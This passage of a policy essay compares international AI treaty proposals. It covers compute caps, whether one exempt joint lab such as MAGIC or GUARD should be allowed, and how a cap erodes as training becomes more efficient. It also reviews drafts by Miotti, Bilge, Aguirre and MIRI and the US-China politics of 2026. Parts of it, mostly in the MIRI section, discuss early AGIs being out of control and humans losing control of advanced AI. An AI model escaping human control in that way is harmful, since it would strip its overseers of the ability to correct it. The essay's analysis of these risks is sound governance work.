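A permitted lab would give its members more to lose by cheating. The others could punish a violator by taking away its income from the lab, its scientists' jobs or its access to models. These penalties are milder than an attack on a data centre, so members would be more likely to use them. Inspectors could also learn from the lab's researchers what a modern training run looks like. Baruch similarly expected his authority's knowledge of weapons to help it catch people making them.

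But the lab's research could also weaken the cap, by speeding up the improvement in methods. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of r every year. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP so that after t years it was

cap = 10^24 / r^t

The estimate cited earlier puts r at about 3. The table also shows what would happen if r were 6, for instance because the lab's discoveries reached everyone else. The times are for sixteen H100-class chips running at the speed assumed earlier. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone could keep up to that many chips unmonitored.

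| Years after the treaty | Cap if progress is threefold a year (FLOP) | Time on sixteen chips | Cap if progress is sixfold a year (FLOP) | Time on sixteen chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months | 1.7 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 40 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 54 days | 4.6 × 10^21 | 7 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 6 days | 1.3 × 10^20 | under 5 hours |

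If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years sixteen chips could train in less than two months a model that would have taken them four years at the start. If it became six times as efficient each year, they would need a week. Lowering the legal cap wouldn't be enough, because inspectors would not be watching such small groups of chips. Governments would also have to reduce the number of chips that people could keep unmonitored.

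A falling cap would also ban work that was legal when the treaty began, so businesses just below the cap would lobby against lowering it. To make delay harder, the treaty could lower the cap by two-thirds every year unless members voted to stop.

Even an automatic schedule would fail if progress came in a jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If a discovery that large leaked from MAGIC, governments would have to cut the cap from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP at once, and the annual meeting that Miotti proposes would be too slow for that.

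The threefold estimate describes a period when companies could test new methods in ever larger training runs. Progress might slow under a cap because most researchers could no longer do that. MAGIC still could, so how fast the cap had to fall would depend partly on how well the lab kept its methods secret. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better methods everywhere, but a treaty that exempted one lab could restrict it only outside that lab.

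MAGIC plans to vet its findings before publishing them, but it is easy to misjudge what will help a rival. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, its official account of how it developed the atomic bomb. Groves supported publication, partly to show what people were free to discuss, and wrongly thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unforeseen problem with the Hanford reactors. Groves removed the passage from the second, but Soviet officials compared the two editions and found it.

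The lab could safely publish the structure of a new drug, which reveals little about how to train the AI that found it. But member states that paid for safety research might be unable to use some of the best results, because a method that makes models safer may also make them cheaper to train.

### Where the politics stands in late 2026

MAGIC's supporters cite polls from 2023. Miotti reports American polls by the AI Policy Institute in which 82% of respondents preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up, and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Neither these questions nor those in the British poll covered whether one international lab should be allowed to continue after everyone else had stopped. Respondents who wanted slower development could equally favour stricter licences or a complete halt.

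Some AI company leaders have moved closer to the idea. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his answer, "I think so". He said he had long hoped that as AGI came near, the best researchers would take the final steps together in an international equivalent of CERN, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. He added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed to at least minimum standards, and that international cooperation was currently difficult.

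Hassabis's offer resembles MAGIC in its lab and its timing, though he did not say that the law should shut out everyone else. The journalist Robert Wright pointed out that such an offer is easy to make when nobody expects the other companies to accept. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A company can bring in outside evaluators without waiting for a treaty.

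In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and the Chinese government calls them the AI dialogue. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the talks are about systems more capable than people.

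Before Trump travelled to China in November, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Shared testing methods could eventually help an inspectorate, but none of the four aims would require either country to disclose its chips or stop a training run.

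After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would control or stifle the technology, but added that "we have to be careful". MAGIC would require the United States to give other countries a vote over its most valuable industry, which Trump's position rules out for now.

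No treaty that combines a training cap with one permitted lab is in force. Some websites announce "Geneva AI Accords" or a "Zurich Accord" on AI, but these announcements are not credible.

A halt has some support in the American Congress. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are.

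Zaidi and Dafoe found that a frightening new technology can quickly turn an extreme proposal into official policy. The United States proposed international ownership of atomic energy ten months after bombing Hiroshima. By then, by their account, its government had largely given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. An American or Chinese offer to share an AI lab would be more convincing if it came with a substantial concession, such as opening a frontier data centre to the other country's inspectors before the treaty required it.

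## Why did many later proposals for a cap leave the lab out?

In October 2023 Andrea Miotti co-wrote two papers that combined a cap on training with a joint lab. The draft treaty he published in November kept the cap but exempted nobody from it. Several later proposals also leave out an exempt lab, though others include one, and few authors explain their choice.

Some of the proposals exempt a joint lab from the cap. Others would have it do research under the same cap as everyone else, and others would start it only once a halt is ending. The rest have no joint lab.

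### The November 2023 draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offered governments a template for a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". Under Article II, every member state would prohibit AI systems above a moratorium threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Members would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they used. There is no exception for an international organisation.

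The ban in Miotti's draft is broader than the MAGIC plan's, which would stop new training but leave existing models in use. The draft covers the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the compute threshold, and doesn't exempt older models. GPT-4 was trained with about 20 times the permitted compute, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw and delete it.

The draft also sets the danger threshold, above which developers face regulation, at 10^21 FLOP. *Taking control* gives no figure. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a single H100-class chip could perform that many operations in about 23 days, so the rules would reach small companies and university departments. But those developers would only have to show that they follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards", such as outside audits and risk assessments. *Taking control* requires evidence that the risk of extinction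 is acceptably low, which nobody knows how to provide.

One definition in Miotti's draft counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers usually train large models mostly with 16-bit or shorter numbers, which chips process faster. A company could therefore claim that most of its training run did not count.

Article VI might reintroduce a lab. Members would negotiate to create an international agency whose main job would be enforcement. The agency would also research "highly powerful" AI to learn how to control it, and would adjust both thresholds. It could lift the moratorium threshold if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

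The draft does not specify which systems the agency could study. Since members must prohibit possession of any system above the threshold, a host country that obeyed Article II could not let the agency keep a copy of GPT-4, let alone train a successor. The agency would have the power to end the cap, but it would have to do its research on models below the threshold unless negotiators gave it an exemption.

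Miotti gives no reason for leaving MAGIC out. His introduction calls the proposal "concrete and promising", but describes MAGIC as an organisation that would oversee a moratorium and does not mention that it would train models above the threshold. The September 2025 revision of *Taking control* still recommends MAGIC, so he probably had not given up on the lab.

A better guess is that he wanted something governments could sign quickly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would enter into force 60 days after two states had ratified it. Two governments could agree on a ban much sooner than they could settle a lab's site, budget and voting rules. The draft also leaves the details of sharing benefits to be worked out later. But with so few ratifications required, two states such as Iceland and Luxembourg could bring the treaty into force without stopping any frontier training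 runs.

### Labs with a ceiling

Miotti borrowed some principles from another 2023 draft, Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), that treaty would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop AI above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, including the laboratory's.

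Bilge's ceiling is only 1.25 times the compute used for GPT-4. His laboratory could have trained and studied a model of that size, but could not have moved on to much larger ones. This partly answers the objection that a frontier too dangerous for companies is too dangerous for a lab, because the laboratory would work at about the scale of a model already in use. The answer weakens as training methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, after three years a run at the ceiling would match one that needed about 7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling as well as the cap.

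The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed in 2024, has a similar structure but sets no numerical limits. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a joint lab would develop AI whose risk exceeded a "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop AI above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. Limits on risk could cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train, which a FLOP cap would miss. But someone would have to estimate the risk before the training run, and that difficulty led other planners to count FLOP.

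An open letter from the same autumn as Miotti's draft also called for both limits and a lab. Loppukilpailija (2023) posted it on the forum LessWrong on 1 November under the title *Urging an International AI Treaty*. Its signatories wanted worldwide limits on the compute used to train any AI model, a commission to monitor compliance, and a "CERN for AI Safety". They also wanted people to have access to models whose abilities stayed within estimated safe limits, to give developers less reason to race.

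The letter describes the lab as a place for safe AI development as well as research. Its demands include no exemption for the lab, so the lab would presumably work under the same limits as everyone else. A supporter of MAGIC could still have signed in good conscience, because a short letter doesn't have to settle whether the lab is exempt.

### The lab returns in *A Narrow Path*

Miotti and Bilge then worked together on *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge et al., 2024), which proposes a response to the risk of extinction. The plan is meant to hold for at least 20 years and lead to a stable situation that countries have agreed on, rather than one that a single country imposes. It includes an international AI lab called GUARD.

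An online commenter on *A Narrow Path* describes its core idea as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with more emphasis on international stability and "a ban on competitors". If the commenter is right, GUARD is a permitted lab in the same sense as MAGIC. A forum comment is weak evidence of an institution's exact powers, but this one is consistent with the fact that both authors had already proposed a joint lab with exclusive rights in 2023.

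One commenter suggested that GUARD raise money as companies do, by selling shares and subscriptions to its models. They thought this would make the plan easier for the industry to accept and speed up GUARD's work. But it would also give GUARD investors who wanted revenue, and freedom from commercial pressure was one of the main arguments for a joint lab.

### Limits set by a regulator

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) starts from the position that people should not build superintelligence because they could not control it. Aguirre wants to "close the gates" to both AGI and superintelligence and to build other kinds of AI instead.

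On the essay's website, Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes hard limits on the compute used for training and for inference, which means running a finished model. China and the United States would first decide independently, for whatever reasons, not to build superintelligence, and would then make an agreement with other countries. An international agency would set the limits and could lower them, or raise them if it had provable guarantees of safety.

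A limit on inference would stop someone from running a legally trained model on a vast number of chips, which a training cap alone allows. It would also make a permitted lab harder to include, because the lab would need one exemption to train a large model and another to run it at scale. Aguirre's condition for raising the limits doesn't by itself favour a single lab, since any developer that could supply the guarantees would have an equal claim to higher limits.

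Aguirre would also put pressure on developers well below the caps, through strict rules on who pays for harm. Keep the Future Human lists exemptions for weak AI, narrow AI, and models under a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. He also hopes for training procedures that produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute behind a model. A company could then show inspectors, without revealing its secrets, that it had stayed under the cap.

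Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the earlier treaty proposals, including three with a joint lab, and recommended a milder "Conditional AI Safety Treaty." Under this treaty, companies could continue to develop models above a compute threshold, subject to audits of the models and of the companies' security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

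Many later proposals rely on government AI institutes instead of a joint lab because this approach combines measures governments could introduce immediately with a structure that can adapt to new research. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries already have such institutes, whereas a joint lab would take years to build. Companies would also keep training frontier models unless auditors objected, so governments would not need a lab to preserve the benefits of frontier AI.

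The audits are the treaty's weak point, as its proposers acknowledge in their own review. Small changes to the wording of a test can change how a model scores, and nobody can list every way an AI might cause harm. The UK institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. If a treaty stops development only when auditors find a problem, development will continue despite any problems they don't think to look for. The institutes would also have to trust one another, because each might have full access only to models built in its own country. China has no official national institute, though researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work.

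### A halt first and perhaps a lab later

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, comes closest to giving a reason for leaving out the lab. They write that governments could deal with the dangers of advanced AI by licensing developers, helping defenders prepare first, starting a joint global project to avoid racing, racing ahead while slowing their opponents, or preventing superintelligence until the world is ready. They cite the MAGIC proposal and Brundage's plan as examples of the joint project. They call prevention the only acceptable choice because alignment research is at too early a stage and the problem is too hard. They write that nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

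Although a regulator is not a lab, "nobody" also includes MAGIC's scientists. MAGIC's planners could reply that they never claimed to know how to align advanced AI, and wanted the lab so they could find out. Scher and colleagues do not address this reply. In their responses to objections, they discuss pausing later, automating alignment research and building defences, but not a joint lab.

Some AI companies hope that early AGIs will solve the alignment problem for them. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may be unable to solve it and may themselves be out of control, while more capable ones would have a better chance but would also be more dangerous. They concede that the plan might work if companies had a detailed version of it and acted with far more caution than the industry shows today, but they still consider it an irresponsible gamble. Their argument applies to some extent to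 a joint lab. MAGIC's planners designed it to be that cautious, so the disagreement is about whether caution would be enough.

Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems. They conclude that such systems should not be trained, even carefully as supporters of a lab might propose, because they think humanity could not recover from a failure at that level.

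#### What MIRI would create instead

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes an Executive Council that decides by consensus, with the United States and China as its only initial members. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor permitted training runs, test new models and update the thresholds. It would not train frontier models, so it would avoid MAGIC's conflict of interest over the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold for up to 30 days without the Council's approval, whereas Miotti's draft relies on a conference that meets at least once a year.

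Without a frontier lab, the technical body would have to learn about dangerous abilities from smaller models. It would still see some progress as methods improved, and its tests might show that the cap had become too loose. The body would keep the detailed results secret unless its director decided releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of extinction.

The technical body could also authorise certain specialised runs, such as those for medicine or narrow safety work. This exception is much smaller than MAGIC's, because it would cover particular runs rather than an organisation.

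#### How the halt could end

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, and leave the details open to debate:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving problems in the field.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored development project exists and proceeds with due caution.

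Under the last condition, a joint project would return at the end of the halt. The project in MIRI's plan would begin after researchers had largely found a way to build advanced AI safely, whereas MAGIC would look for that way itself.

They would have to find it by studying existing models and those below the cap. This is less restrictive than it would have been in 2023. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025, according to MIRI, an estimated 30 models had been. Researchers could keep studying those models under MIRI's agreement, whereas Miotti's draft would have required countries to get rid of them.

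Some critics object that the agreement has no exit plan. A participant in the online discussion *New report* replies that the agreement's governing body could relax the rules once people produced credible safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a set limit. The participant thinks anything more specific would be false precision. That is fair, but any fundamental change requires the Council's consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after everyone else was satisfied, perhaps because it expected the other to benefit more from the joint project.

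### Exceptions by vote

A related treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft has the same cap of 10^24 FLOP and the same lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. It also accounts for number format, which Miotti's definition left out, by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

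The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have seats, but no veto. The council could vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the cap, as long as the agency's head considered them safe. Two-thirds is ten votes, so the ten elected members could approve an exemption that all five permanent members opposed.

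The agency probably could not use this power to set up a lab like MAGIC. An exemption for safety evaluations might cover a large model that researchers trained to study how it fails, but Article I forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. MAGIC would eventually train ever larger general-purpose models, which would probably break that rule however carefully the scientists worked. Members can also fund research on alignment and interpretability, so safety research would continue without a frontier lab.

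### Several companies moving slowly

The AI Futures Project's plan of July 2026 instead calls for slowing research, making AI labs more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on the scenario *AI 2027*. Larsen would like development to take many years, "maybe a decade or so".

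Under this plan, several companies would keep building more capable systems, slowly and with outside verification. Inspectors would have a harder task than under a fixed cap, because they could not treat every very large training run as a violation and would have to judge whether each company was keeping to the agreed pace. In return, no single organisation would control the frontier.

Scher and colleagues thank both Kokotajlo and Larsen for comments on earlier versions of MIRI's agreement, but note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse it. The two groups therefore had some knowledge of each other's arguments when they reached different designs. MIRI's would stop frontier training, Kokotajlo and Larsen's would spread it out, and neither would put it in a single lab.

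### The proposals in order

| Proposal | Date | Who could go above the cap | Joint lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge's treaty | 2023 | The joint lab, up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Exempt |
| Open letter posted by Loppukilpailija | November 2023 | No exemption listed | Apparently under the cap |
| Miotti's draft treaty | November 2023 | Nobody, unless the agency lifts the ban | Research agency under the cap |
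| Framework convention by Cass-Beggs and others | 2024 | The joint lab, up to "unacceptable" risk | Exempt |
| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | GUARD, by one reader's account | Apparently exempt |
| *Keep the Future Human* | March 2025 | Nobody, unless the agency raises the limits | Not required for raising the limits |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | 2025 | Companies, unless auditors find unacceptable risk | None |
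| Treaty accompanying the book | 2025 | Particular activities approved by a two-thirds vote | None |
| MIRI's agreement | November 2025 | Some specialised runs | Possibly, as the halt ends |
| AI Futures plan | July 2026 | Several companies, slowly and under verification | None |

Proposals without an exempt lab are more common from 2025 on, but some proposals still include one. The revised *Taking control* does, and Forethought's Intelsat plan of January 2026 has a project with exclusive rights. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, the 2026 proposal to let member states switch the lab off, builds directly on MAGIC.

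The change also came more from new authors, such as MIRI's researchers and the AI Futures Project, than from earlier authors changing their minds. The only clear case of an earlier author dropping the lab is Miotti's November draft treaty, and he later returned to the idea. In June 2026, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) called on countries to ban superintelligence. That demand is compatible with MAGIC, which also could not build a superintelligence until it had proof of safety.

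### Reasons on record

Only two objections to a single frontier lab clearly come from the people who wrote these plans. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could align the systems such a lab would build. Kokotajlo, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, objects to any AI monopoly.

The objections lead to different policies. Someone who thinks no developer can succeed will want them all to stop, whether there are five companies or one lab. Someone who mainly fears a monopoly may prefer several companies, as long as they go slowly enough. If researchers found a reliable method of alignment, MIRI's main objection would disappear, but Kokotajlo's would become more urgent because whoever ran the lab could then control what it built.

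One early reader of Miotti's draft was glad that it exempted no lab. This reaction suggests that the omission appealed to people worried about AI, but it doesn't show why Miotti left the lab out.

### Reasons the authors may have had

**A lab would conflict with limits on research.** This is the best supported of the unstated reasons. Under MIRI's agreement, the technical body would control or prohibit research that significantly advances general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or sharply reduces the compute needed to train it. Some of MAGIC's safety work, such as rebuilding GPT-4 as a smaller network, would fall under those restrictions.

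Article VIII of the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would go further, restricting research into better methods for frontier models and into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The restriction could cover some of the work on unconventional designs that MAGIC's planners hoped might be safer.

A lab could also make violations harder to prove. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. But if a permitted lab kept inventing methods, a company caught with a new one could claim that it had leaked from the lab. Inspectors would need to know the lab's secrets to check that claim.

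Scher and colleagues do not make this argument against a joint lab. Their rules allow "controlled" research that the technical body monitors, and they could have put a small frontier programme in that category. They didn't, which suggests that their doubts about alignment came first.

Leaving out the lab also makes a cap harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, many of whom would lose their jobs. MIRI points to a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work as an alternative to weapons development. A joint safety lab could do the same for AI researchers, even if it never trained a model above the cap.

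**A ban alone might be easier to agree on.** MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each tracks its own chips. Later they would notify each other of large training runs and test ways to verify limits. None of these steps requires the two countries to share scientists or models, or to persuade competing companies to merge. Under Miotti's draft, a country could also leave easily by giving six months' notice, but it would find it harder to recover money and staff it had put into a lab.

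MAGIC's planners expected a share of the lab's discoveries to attract countries with no frontier developers. MIRI's agreement would instead offer access to AI infrastructure. Under the treaty that accompanies the book, only members could own AI chips powerful enough to need supervision. Access to chips is probably a stronger incentive to join than discoveries a lab has yet to make, but denying them to non-members is also a threat, and countries that join under threat may leave when they can.

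MIRI's plan counts against the idea that MIRI left out the lab to attract more members. MIRI wants to limit how many countries have a say in changing the agreement, so that the agreement can be updated quickly. If its priority had been the widest possible coalition, it would have offered more countries a vote.

**A rule without exceptions is simpler.** Under the treaty that accompanies the book, anyone who trains above the limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Governments could act on that assumption without proving what a developer intended. They would also not have to explain why a foreign-led lab may train above the limits when their own companies may not.

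But simplicity can't have been the main aim, since the same treaty allows exceptions by vote for cars and medicine. One declared lab would complicate inspection less than dozens of exempted projects. Baruch expected that giving his proposed atomic authority a monopoly would make inspection easier.

**The phrase "CERN for AI" had become vague.** By 2025 it covered so many kinds of project that someone who wanted a strict halt had reason to avoid it. But none of these treaties gives this as a reason, and it doesn't fit MIRI's case. Scher and colleagues accurately describe MAGIC as a joint development project meant to prevent racing, so they understood what its planners wanted and still preferred that nobody build the systems yet.
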